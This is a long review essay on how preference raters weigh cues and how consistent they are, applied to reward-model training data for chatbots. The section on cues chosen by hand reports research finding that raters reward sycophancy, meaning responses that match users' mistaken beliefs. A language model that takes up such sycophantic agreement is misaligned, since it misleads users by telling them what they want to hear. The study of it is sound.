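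When cues are correlated, different measures of a cue's importance often give different results. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues for the raw regression weight, which is the expected change in the mark for one more unit of the cue, such as 0.3 points per extra source. This weight should stay the same in a sample where long responses rarely cite sources, while the simple correlation between sources and marks would change. But the weight depends on the cue's unit, so to rank 0.3 points per source against 0.2 points per hundred words, a researcher has to decide how large a typical difference in each cue is.

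### What psychologists found

Reviews of policy-capturing research, including one by Brehmer and Brehmer in 1988, have reached similar conclusions for many kinds of judges and tasks. As Dhami and colleagues summarize them, a weighted sum of a few cues describes most people's judgments well, although people are somewhat inconsistent. Judges who do the same task weight the cues differently, and their descriptions of their own policies tend to differ from the policies researchers capture.

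In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) apply these findings to people who label text. They add that patterns in which the effect of one cue depends on another usually explain only a small part of the variance. Even people with a lot of experience with the task differ substantially in how they weight cues.

The good fit of weighted sums is convenient for analyzing preference data, but we can infer little from it about how raters think. Hogarth and Karelaia found that sensible shortcuts and weighted sums usually lead to the same choice. The gap between the policies raters state and those captured from their choices matters more in practice. A rater may sincerely report that accuracy comes first and still choose the longer response whenever the two differ much in length. A developer who only asks raters what they value would miss the preference for length.

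### Artificial cases and natural ones

Brunswik objected to factorial designs because they remove the links between cues. Outside the laboratory, people learn which cues go together, so they can substitute one for another that is missing. A factorial design can produce combinations that never occur naturally, such as an answer that cites ten sources but gets 7 + 5 wrong. A rater who has never seen such a response has no settled way of judging it for the researcher to capture.

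Brunswik's alternative, representative design, samples cases from the environment in which people normally judge. Hammond later also allowed invented cases if they kept the natural ranges and correlations of the cues. Even studies in Brunswik's tradition often do neither. Of the 74 that Dhami and colleagues reviewed, 32 used real cases. Of the 42 that used invented cases, 33 had factorial designs, and none of those 33 screened out unrealistic combinations of cues.

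The evidence that unrepresentative cases change the results is less clear than Brunswik's argument suggests. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared policies captured from representative and unrepresentative cases. Six reported differences and three did not. In one of the six, Phelps and Shanteau (1978) asked seven livestock experts to judge the breeding quality of pigs. The experts seemed to use nine to eleven cues each when they judged 64 invented pigs described on paper, but fewer than three when they judged eight photographs of real pigs. A regression on eight cases can hardly detect more than a few cues, so the contrast is probably exaggerated. In one of the three studies that found no difference, the cues had the same order of importance for labour arbitrators in invented pay disputes as in real ones.

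A study of recruiters is closer to preference rating because it involves reading documents. In *The importance of representative design in judgment tasks* (2002), 40 recruiters judged either 60 actual résumés or profiles summarising the cues in them. With the profiles, the recruiters judged the applicants more favourably and used the cues differently. They also agreed with one another more, and regressions explained more of the variance in their judgments. This fits Karelaia and Hogarth's finding that policy fit is lower when judges have to work out the cue values themselves. A developer who wants to know how raters weigh sources and mistakes should therefore study choices between whole responses, not between lists of their features.

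### Finding the cues automatically

Preference datasets already contain choices, often tens of thousands, between whole responses whose cues keep their natural correlations, but they don't include a list of those cues. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method that identifies the cues from the data.

The method first turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that a language model computes to represent the meaning of a text. Subtracting B's embedding from A's represents how the two responses differ, but a reader can't interpret the individual numbers. The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the difference from just 32 features. On average, only four features may be non-zero for any pair, which pushes each one to represent a single recurring kind of difference.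 A feature's value is positive when A has more of that quality and negative when B does. The training does not use the raters' choices.

Next, to name each feature, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". Another model then picks which response fits the description better in each of 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if these answers correlate significantly with the feature's actual values. About 20 of the 32 features passed this test in a typical dataset.

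The last step is policy capturing. For each named feature, the researchers fit a logistic regression that predicts the choice from the feature and the difference in word count. They then convert the result into a change in win rate, which is how much more often A wins when A has more of the feature than when B does, with length held constant.

They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing most of the prompts that have an objectively correct answer. Embeddings probably do not capture whether an answer is correct, and on such prompts correctness may be the main reason raters prefer one response to another. The results therefore show what raters reward in advice, opinion and conversation, but provide little evidence of how well raters recognise a correct proof.

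To check how much the features miss, the researchers compared them with an ordinary reward model trained on the same choices. They scored each by the probability that it gives a higher prediction to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that A lost. Guessing scores 0.5. On data from LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so the features achieved 93 per cent of the reward model's gain over chance. They achieved 77 per cent on PRISM but only 30 per cent on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early preference data. The average across the datasets was 67 per cent.

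The figure for HH-RLHF may be low partly because the features come from the responses alone, and whether a refusal or a joke is welcome depends on what the user asked. In a separate test, combining information about the prompt with the embeddings improved prediction more on HH-RLHF than on average. The high figure for LMArena shows that a few readable cues can predict votes nearly as well as a reward model, though the reward model may rely on different cues that lead to similar predictions.

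Some raters in Community Alignment, another of the datasets, explained their choices in writing. For 60 per cent of 5,000 choices, the explanation mentioned at least one feature active in that pair, according to an AI judge. Inactive features matched 33 per cent of the time. This is a weaker test of self-knowledge than the psychologists' comparisons, because an explanation counted as a match if it mentioned the right topic, even if the rater's preference was in the opposite direction.

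### What the choices reward

The table shows some of the largest or most telling effects.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Concrete steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
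| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | States definite opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Slang and informal language | +7 |

A change of 19 points means that a response with headings and lists wins about 60 per cent of the time against one of equal length without them. A response that refuses wins only about 35 per cent of the time against one that doesn't.

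These numbers are associations. Each regression controls only for length, so the estimate for formatting includes the effect of anything else that tends to accompany it. If better chatbots use more headings, for example, part of the 19 points may come from the quality of their answers. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure the features cause the choices, and point out that a reward model can learn a feature either way. A developer could measure the effect of headings alone by removing them from some responses, leaving the words unchanged, and asking raters to choose again.

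The refusal feature also needs careful interpretation, because the pairs with its strongest values came from requests for toxic or sexual content, where one chatbot correctly refused and the other complied. LMArena's users nearly always voted for the one that complied. But in HH-RLHF, responses that went along with violent or illegal requests won less often.

To test such contrasts directly, the researchers had a language model look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. The effects of several features changed sign between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on LMArena and Reddit but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Raters on LMArena favored an informal tone, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of all the features tested. Responses that stressed harms and drawbacks did well on Reddit and badly in Community Alignment.

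The datasets differ in too many ways to attribute these reversals to the people alone. PRISM encouraged participants to discuss contentious topics such as abortion and religion, while LMArena's users ask whatever they like. The Reddit data come from forum users' votes on comments rather than from choices between two responses, and the researchers kept only pairs in which one comment had at least twice as many votes as the other. Whether people reward jokes may depend more on the setting than on the person. Whatever the reason, the opposite weights partly cancel when a developer mixes the datasets.

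### A cue has to vary

If both responses in every pair are equally polite, the difference in politeness is always zero, and any weight on politeness fits the choices equally well. The raters may care a great deal about politeness, but their choices cannot show it. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how the responses differ, from those the raters express in their choices. A developer can check how the responses differ before paying for any labels.

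PRISM and Community Alignment both asked participants to start conversations about values, but the responses participants saw varied in different ways. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the topic. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they discuss social justice or the environment. PRISM therefore provides little evidence about how much people want a chatbot to mention the environment.

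Deliberately adding variety brings back Brunswik's problem. The 34-point penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment is surprising, because three quarters of the raters described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. In one example, a beginner asked for help building a website, and the rejected response opened with the environmental impact of web hosting. The instruction to produce diverse values had put sustainability into conversations where it didn't belong, and the raters seem to have rejected it as irrelevant. Their choices don't show whether they would also reject it if a user asked how to cut a house's carbon emissions.

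### Cues chosen by hand

Before automatic methods existed, researchers tested cues they already suspected of influencing raters. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether raters reward sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the part of HH-RLHF in which raters had chosen the more helpful response. The language model GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, assertive or empathetic they were and whether they matched the user's views. Each feature got a value of 1, 0 or −1.

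A single logistic regression then estimated all 23 weights together. It assumed at the outset that each weight was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, which keeps chance patterns from producing large weights. The regression predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

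Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature had a large effect. All else equal, a response with one of the strongest features would beat a response without it about 56 per cent of the time, a change of 12 points on the scale in the table above.

The close match with a large preference model seems to conflict with the poor performance of the automatic features on HH-RLHF. The results are based on different selections of prompts and measures of accuracy, but the kind of feature probably matters too. GPT-4 read the prompt as well as the responses, and deciding which response is more truthful is itself a judgment of quality. Such features predict choices well but explain less than simple ones, because they don't show what in the text made a response seem truthful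 to GPT-4 or whether the rater noticed the same thing.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used people to label the features. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each of 900 texts, most of them written by language models, contained any of ten kinds of error. A different group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. A regression of quality on the errors gave the largest weight to refusing a reasonable request. Factual errors and misstatements of what the user had written also lowered the ratings, but by much less.

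Four of the ten errors, including harmful content and bad grammar, got no weight. Each occurred in fewer than 1 per cent of the texts, so these cues, too, barely varied. The researchers expect that harmful content would matter if it were more common.

The study also shows why ratings of separate qualities are hard to interpret. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers a text written for a different prompt. Such a text should score badly for relevance, but the number of false statements in it does not depend on the prompt. The crowdworkers still reported more factual errors in these texts. Apparently, their poor impression of the whole response influenced their answers to the narrower questions.

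This problem could affect NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, whose raters score each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A regression of helpfulness on the other four scores looks like policy capturing, but the same person gives all five. A strong weight on correctness could mean that the rater checked the facts and rewarded accuracy, or that the rater liked the response and therefore assumed it was correct. Having one group rate the features and another give the overall judgment, as in the study by Hosking and colleagues, avoids part of this problem.

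In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked native Japanese speakers to compare two Japanese recordings with an English original. Three listeners judged each pair on the speaker's voice, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio defects, and chose the better recording overall. The equally weighted sum of their votes on these five dimensions predicted the overall preference in 93.0 per cent of pairs.

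The result suggests that the five dimensions cover most of what the listeners cared about. The listeners may still have cared about some dimensions more than others, since equal weights can predict almost as well as the right ones, as in the earlier example with mistakes and sources. The same listeners also supplied the votes and the overall choice, so a general liking for one recording could have influenced both.

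### One policy or many

Most of these studies fit one set of weights to everyone's choices. Judges differ widely in psychological studies, so the pooled weights may not describe any individual rater. The Community Alignment dataset records which rater made each choice, and many raters judged enough conversations for Movva and colleagues to estimate separate weights for each of those raters.

A multilevel model was used to estimate how much raters differ in the weight they give each feature, assuming that these weights are normally distributed around the group's average. Raters differed most over paragraphs and bullet points. The average weight on paragraphs was −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between raters, while no other feature had a standard deviation above 0.22. The model implies that 18 per cent of raters prefer paragraphs, although the pooled data show a strong dislike of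 them.

Carelessness can't explain this minority, because noise shrinks all of a rater's estimated weights towards zero but does not turn a dislike into a liking. Noise could explain some of the differences in how strongly raters dislike paragraphs.

Giving each rater a personal weight for this one feature improved the prediction of that rater's other choices by about 1 per cent after 16 conversations. The preference for paragraphs also varied with age, gender and education, so a developer might be able to predict a rater's policy from such traits.

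Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, examined that question for a different task, rating how hateful or offensive online comments are. Their multilevel models included traits of the raters, features of the text and combinations of the two. They also gave each rater and each comment its own baseline, so that a generally strict rater or a plainly offensive comment would not distort the other estimates. In one dataset, with 262 raters and 1,500 comments, seven effects were clear enough to keep. Five were features of the text, such as the number of hateful words, and none was a trait of the rater alone. The other two were combinations, one of which was that hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's.

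A second dataset also showed no clear effect of any trait alone. An earlier analysis of the first dataset found such effects, but it lacked the personal baselines, which Maurer and colleagues suggest may explain the difference. The features that mattered varied considerably between datasets. If preference rating is similar, a developer could not learn much from a rater's age about whether the rater is generous or strict, but it might help predict how the rater responds to particular features.

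### What raters read before they choose

A regression can show that a cue had no weight, but not whether the rater considered the cue and dismissed it or never saw it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded what raters read by blurring the prompt and both responses, so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Three hundred people each judged ten pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, with three people assigned to each of 1,000 pairs.

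Raters often decided before they had finished reading. They rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more and more towards the end, and they skipped significantly more of the response they later rejected. A mistake or a helpful warning in the last paragraph may therefore have no effect on the label, even if the rater would have cared about it. Showing raters shorter responses, or asking them about the final part of each one, might change the captured weights without changing the raters' values.

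Raters reread some part of the material in 54 per cent of trials. They reread the response they eventually chose more often than the one they rejected (38 per cent of trials against 25 per cent). Among those who reread anything, 74 per cent returned to the chosen response last, apparently to confirm a decision they had nearly made.

Raters who agreed with each other reread more often, while those who disagreed switched between the two responses more often and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. These differences are too small to identify a bad label, but a developer could use them to choose pairs for a second opinion. Raters read almost the same proportion of the words whether they agreed or not. This doesn't show that skipping text is harmless, because two raters who both miss a mistake in the last paragraph will agree with each other.

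The method itself may make people skip more, because every word takes effort to reveal. Some participants in a pilot study complained that the mouse slowed them down. On the other hand, the researchers left out the longest tenth of the texts, and the longest remaining response had 338 words. Raters who compare much longer responses have more reason to stop early.

### When a weight is a mistake

Whether a captured weight is an error depends on how the feature affects the answer. Rewarding bullet points is a mistake if they make answers worse, but not if they make answers easier to use. To calculate matching (G), a researcher also needs the weights that predict the criterion. Brehmer (1994), in *The Psychology of Linear Judgment Models*, similarly argued that policy capturing studies, which examine only cues and judgments, are too limited to explain human judgment, and that researchers must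 also model the task. Only 23 of the 143 studies reviewed by Dhami and colleagues measured how accurate the judges were.

The work on assertiveness by Hosking and colleagues comes closest to this comparison for raters of language models. In a second experiment, they instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, without showing crowdworkers the instruction, and checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves. Excluding refusals, crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. The crowdworkers also thought that cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, while the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

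The researchers controlled the tone, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a regression on existing data, although their instructions also changed the length and content of the answers. The criterion is weaker because the researchers did the labelling themselves, knowing what they expected to find, and they say their labels are not strictly unbiased.

Sharma and colleagues tested sycophancy using cases in which the user holds a mistaken belief. People tended to prefer a response that corrected the user, but sometimes chose a well-written one that confirmed the mistake. In these cases, agreeing with the user always means repeating a mistake. In ordinary conversations, users are often right, and a response that agrees with them may be the more accurate one. Whether raters gave agreement too much weight in the 15,000 everyday pairs therefore depends on how often those users were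 right, which nobody recorded.

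## How often raters contradict themselves

A rater is inconsistent if they answer the same question differently on different occasions. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) takes its terms from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, who distinguished stability (one person's agreement with themselves over time) from reproducibility (agreement between people) and accuracy (agreement with a standard). Preference projects often measure reproducibility, because several raters label the same pair anyway. They rarely measure stability, because that means paying raters to answer the same question again.

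### Why agreement between raters is no substitute

Suppose two raters agree on 68 per cent of pairs. They may have identical tastes but each choose against them at random a fifth of the time. Or they may both be perfectly consistent but have tastes that differ on 32 per cent of pairs. Retest agreement would be 68 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second.

If lapses are independent, raters on average agree with themselves at least as often as with each other, because two raters can differ in taste as well as in their lapses. Agreement between raters therefore sets a lower limit on self-agreement, but the true figure may be far higher. Zhang and colleagues report agreement between raters of 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Either value could come from careless raters or from very steady raters whose tastes differ.

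*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured both kinds of agreement on a related task, in which eight people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. Each person saw three pairs again with the responses in reverse order. Agreement between raters was lowest for similarity of meaning, at 0.33 on a scale like the one above, and highest for similarity of form, at 0.61. Yet raters repeated their exact rating of meaning in 19 of 24 cases and of form in 18 of 24, and no repeat was off by more than one point. The raters evidently had steady but different ideas of what counts as the same meaning, although the repeats came soon enough that some people may have remembered their answers.

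Pooling labels hides inconsistency even more. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, splits its labels into random halves and gets nearly the same results from each, with a reliability of about 0.97. An average of 100 labels would be that reliable even if each label had a reliability of only 0.25.

### A retest of preferences about AI memory

The most direct evidence on chatbot preferences comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember facts about their users. Participants compared two responses to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one of the responses could draw on stored information about them. They answered on a five-point scale, with "much better" for either response at the ends and "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing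 their earlier choices.

| First choice | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Nearly a third of the choices changed, even though the raters should have found this task easier than most. They were judging answers to their own questions, so they did not have to guess what the user wanted, and the researchers had used an AI model to select pairs that differed substantially.

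The 68 per cent figure may slightly understate consistency. All 75 first choices favoured one response, so a rater who moved to "about the same" three days later counts as having changed sides. Some of the 24 changes may be moves to a tie rather than to the other response.

The sample is also small. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 57 to 79 per cent, and it should be wider because the 75 comparisons come from only ten people. The difference between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction but could be chance. At 58.6 per cent, the slight preferences are hard to distinguish from random choices. The researchers considered them too unreliable for testing their reward model and used only the strong ones.

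### What 68 per cent implies about one label

Retest agreement compares two fallible labels, so it is lower than the accuracy of either. Suppose every pair is equally hard, and each label matches the rater's usual choice with probability p. The two labels agree if both match the usual choice or both miss it:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

The solution is p = 0.8, so each label matches the rater's usual choice 80 per cent of the time.

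This is the most favourable reading. The same 68 per cent would result if raters had firm preferences on 36 per cent of pairs and tossed a coin on the rest. A label would then match the usual choice only 68 per cent of the time, counting a coin toss as right half the time. Other mixtures of easy and hard pairs give match rates between this one and the most favourable one.

The normal model used earlier is one such mixture, with many close calls and few easy ones. Its formula gives a retest reliability of sin(π × 0.18), or about 0.54, and a label matches the rater's stable preference on 76 per cent of pairs. Cues cannot explain the variance from one day to the next, so policy fit (R_s) cannot exceed √0.54, or about 0.73, even with a complete list of cues.

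The same limit applies to achievement, so even if these raters weighed every cue perfectly in a fully predictable task, their judgments would correlate at most 0.73 with the criterion. The average R_s in the psychological studies was about 0.8, so the memory study suggests that preference raters are less consistent than most judges in those experiments. This is uncertain, because the confidence interval for agreement translates into a limit on R_s between 0.48 and 0.88.

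A reward model can predict a rater's labels more often than the rater repeats them, so retest agreement is not a ceiling on the model's accuracy, though people sometimes treat it as one. In the equal-difficulty case, a model that always predicts the rater's usual choice would match 80 per cent of labels from a rater who repeats only 68 per cent. The memory study's reward model predicted 72.8 per cent of strong preferences, just below their retest agreement of 73.9 per cent. By the same calculation, the ceiling could be as high as 85 per cent, so the model may still have had room to improve.

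### Different scores for similar items

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. The researchers paired similar prompts that the same person had rated. They measured similarity by comparing the prompts' embeddings, on a scale where 1 means identical, and set the threshold at 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

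By this test, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent in PRISM, and 240 of 673 (35.7 per cent) in PluriHarms. The median rater's own rate was 56.4 per cent in PRISM and 36.7 per cent in PluriHarms.

The PRISM figures are not retest rates, because similar prompts can have very different responses. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 70, the rater may have liked one response better. An appendix with a much larger pool of pairs also suggests that unsteady raters are not the main cause. If they were, the rate of inconsistency should fall as the prompts become more alike, but it was about 54 per cent at a prompt similarity of 0.6 and about 55 per cent when the prompts were identical.

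When the researchers kept only cases with the same prompt, response and model, 44 remained in which a person had clearly contradicted themselves, by 35 points on average. But they had selected these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, and they did not count how often people scored identical items alike. They acknowledge that the 44 cases can't show how common such contradictions are.

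They sorted the 44 cases into four types:

| Type | Example from PRISM | Cases | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference | The same polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask the question more carefully |
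| Measurement artifact: the rater misread or misunderstood | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

The types are useful because they call for different remedies, but the count of each type depends heavily on interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar content as non-attitudes. A rater who cares about friendliness but moved the slider carelessly would look the same as one with no preference. They accept that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

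A rater's scores can also change without changing which response they prefer. A rater who is stricter on Tuesday than on Monday gives every response a lower score, but may still rank the same one first. We therefore can't use the PRISM results to estimate how often the same people would reverse a pairwise label.

PluriHarms has no identical repeats, but three of its seven similar pairs are essentially the same request in different words. On these, 16.7 per cent of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, the average rating was 79.6 for one wording and 64.7 for the other. Raters as a group evidently found one version more alarming, so the differences reflect a shared reaction to the wording as much as personal inconsistency. In the pair about looking for security flaws in an app, the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22.2 per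 cent of raters gave the two wordings scores more than 30 points apart. These differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so they are better evidence that individual raters were inconsistent.

### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

In PluriHarms, less consistent raters judged prompts to be less harmful. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65, and the less consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency makes harm ratings more permissive rather than adding symmetric noise.

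But the measure of inconsistency here compares scores for prompts on the same theme, rather than for repeated or even closely similar prompts. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, the researchers divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected in a random selection of the same rater's scores. A high ratio means that the rater gave very different scores to prompts on the same theme, but different scores may have been appropriate.

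Strictness alone can produce the correlation. Suppose half of the prompts are harmless, and each harmful theme contains equal numbers of mild and severe prompts. A strict rater gives 100 to every harmful prompt and 0 to the rest. The scores within each harmful theme never vary, so the ratio is 0, and the average rating is 50. A lenient rater gives 100 to the severe prompts and 0 to the rest, so the ratio is 1.33 and the average rating is 25. Each rater would repeat their own scores if asked again, but the lenient one looks inconsistent.

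Real noise could also lower harm ratings on dangerous prompts, even if the rater isn't permissive. Someone who moves a 0-to-100 slider at random will average 50. If careful raters average 80 on dangerous prompts, a person who answers a fifth of them at random will average 74. On harmless prompts, the same carelessness would raise the ratings. Researchers could test this explanation by analyzing the two kinds of prompt separately, but not by using a single average for each rater.

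The finding is therefore better evidence that strictness is linked to how evenly a person scores a theme than it is evidence of biased noise. To test for biased noise, researchers would need to show the same people the same prompts again and check whether the scores that change move in one direction. They could also estimate each rater's strictness separately. *Rating the Raters* (2026) does this by giving every rater a severity parameter in a Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing. The case for biased noise would be stronger if raters with more retest error were still more lenient on prompts they understood well.

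The flipped verdicts don't show that filtering improves the labels either. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether a prompt scored above 50. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent raters instead of from everyone, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent ones. Verdicts on prompts near 50 will flip whenever the raters become slightly stricter or more lenient, and nobody can tell which verdicts were right without an independent criterion.

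### Why answers change

Inattention is the simplest explanation for why raters contradict themselves. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) lists it alongside fatigue, lack of expertise, ambiguous instructions and poor task design as reasons why a label may not match what the rater thinks. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention cannot be the only cause, because inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. But these checks are usually easy, and a rater can pass them and still skim a long response.

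Close calls probably account for much of the rest. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes the answers a rater would consistently accept from the single answer a forced choice requires. A rater who finds both responses acceptable may pick A one day and B the next without changing their mind about either. Small influences can then decide the label, such as which response came first or which consideration the rater thought of. The neutral answer about Kanye West could seem balanced if the rater was thinking about fairness, and evasive if they wanted a direct reply.

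Raters also contradict their earlier labels because they get better at the task. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares people's labels for the same texts before and after a long annotation project. When a rater has improved, the developer should prefer the later labels. Counting these changes as noise would penalise the raters who learned most.

Even when an expert changes labels on a second reading, the changes can follow a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the function of each, then repeat the work months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently, with a similar sequence of functions shifted by one step. One expert's labels for myths are weak evidence about preference raters, but this shift would have counted as a series of unrelated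 errors in a simple retest score.

Time may also matter, though the evidence is indirect. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), agreement between people labelling the same tweets was 0.98 when they worked within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they worked more than a day apart. Drifting standards could explain the drop, but so could two other factors. The near-perfect agreement within a minute suggests that some raters may have worked together, and more of the widely spaced labels came from later batches, when the raters were under academic pressure.

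### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory, a method from educational measurement, divides the variance in scores among the things being judged, the judges, the tasks and their combinations. It can separate only the factors that the study varied. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to essays by 30 students, with two human raters and no second round of scoring. If one rater marks an essay unusually low, the analysis can't separate a lasting dislike of that essay from tiredness that afternoon, and both end up in the residual. A "noise audit", in which an organization gives the same cases to several of its professionals, has the same limit unless some of them judge a case twice.

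In the data Chew and colleagues used, four people labelled whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four people judged all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. Under each of two definitions of error, the researchers estimated how much the risk of error, in log-odds, varied between items and between people.

| Definition of error | Variance between items | Variance between raters |
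|---|---|---|
| The label differs from the consensus | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| The rater later rejects their own label | 0.00 | 1.41 |

Self-contradiction depended mostly on the rater, unlike departures from the consensus, which depended mostly on the item. In the second model, an average rater rejects about 7 per cent of their own labels. A rater one standard deviation less consistent than average rejects 21 per cent, and a rater one standard deviation more consistent rejects 2 per cent. A developer who checked only for departures from the consensus would miss most of this difference between raters.

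With four raters, the estimate of how much people vary is very rough. The second round was also less demanding than a true retest, because it is easier to accept an argument one wrote earlier than to reach the same answer again from scratch. That may be one reason why 7 per cent is so far below the 32 per cent of choices that changed in the memory study.

### The rater-state hypothesis

A rater's changes of mind may not all average out. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters under sustained stress, for instance from reading disturbing material all day, might come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. The same person would choose differently when rested, so the effect would show up as inconsistency. But if many raters were under similar stress, their choices would all shift in the same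 direction.

The effects of a rater's state, such as stress, average out only if they are as likely to favour one kind of response as the other. Suppose raters make 20 per cent of their choices under stress, and stress raises the probability of picking the more validating response by 15 percentage points. If the two responses are otherwise equally good, the validating one wins 53 per cent of comparisons instead of 50. A reward model that fits these choices will score it 0.12 points higher, and collecting more labels will not remove the difference.

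Shared working conditions also make raters less independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure.

This is still a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it but no data from raters. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and the authors say that little is known about people who compare chatbot responses. Only one of their five predictions is directly about raters. It is that the preference for validation grows with exposure to disturbing content, and testing it requires company records. The planned pilot instead measures emotional language in three versions of the open model Tulu 3. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that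 model's training, so even a positive result could not show that stressed people were responsible. The authors present the pilot only as a test of their measuring tools.

### How many repeats to buy, and where to place them

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that routine projects repeat 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5 per cent of 10,000 labels adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. For important datasets that will be widely used, they suggest judging 20 to 30 per cent of the items again after one or two weeks.

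Twenty repeats are too few to judge an individual rater from pairwise choices. If the developer flagged anyone who gave the same answer on ten or fewer of 20 repeats, it would catch only 59 per cent of raters who choose at random. It would also wrongly flag about 7 per cent of raters whose true retest agreement is 68 per cent. Reliably distinguishing these two kinds of rater takes about 45 repeats per rater. Splitting a single rater's variance into its parts takes several hundred, as calculated earlier.

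About 350 repeats across the whole project would be enough to estimate retest agreement to within five percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if they come from only a few raters. It therefore makes sense to start with a few repeats for every rater. If 50 raters each judge 400 pairs, giving each rater 20 repeats adds 5 per cent to the cost and provides 1,000 repeats in total. The developer can then give another 40 to each rater with low agreement before deciding whether to retrain or remove anyone.

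Circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, are a cheaper but weaker sign of inconsistency than retests. A perfectly consistent rater with a clear ranking never makes them. A rater who matches their usual choice 80 per cent of the time makes them in 16 per cent of triples, and one who chooses at random does so in 25 per cent. This 9-point gap is half the gap between the two raters' retest scores (68 and 50 per cent), and each triple requires three labels.

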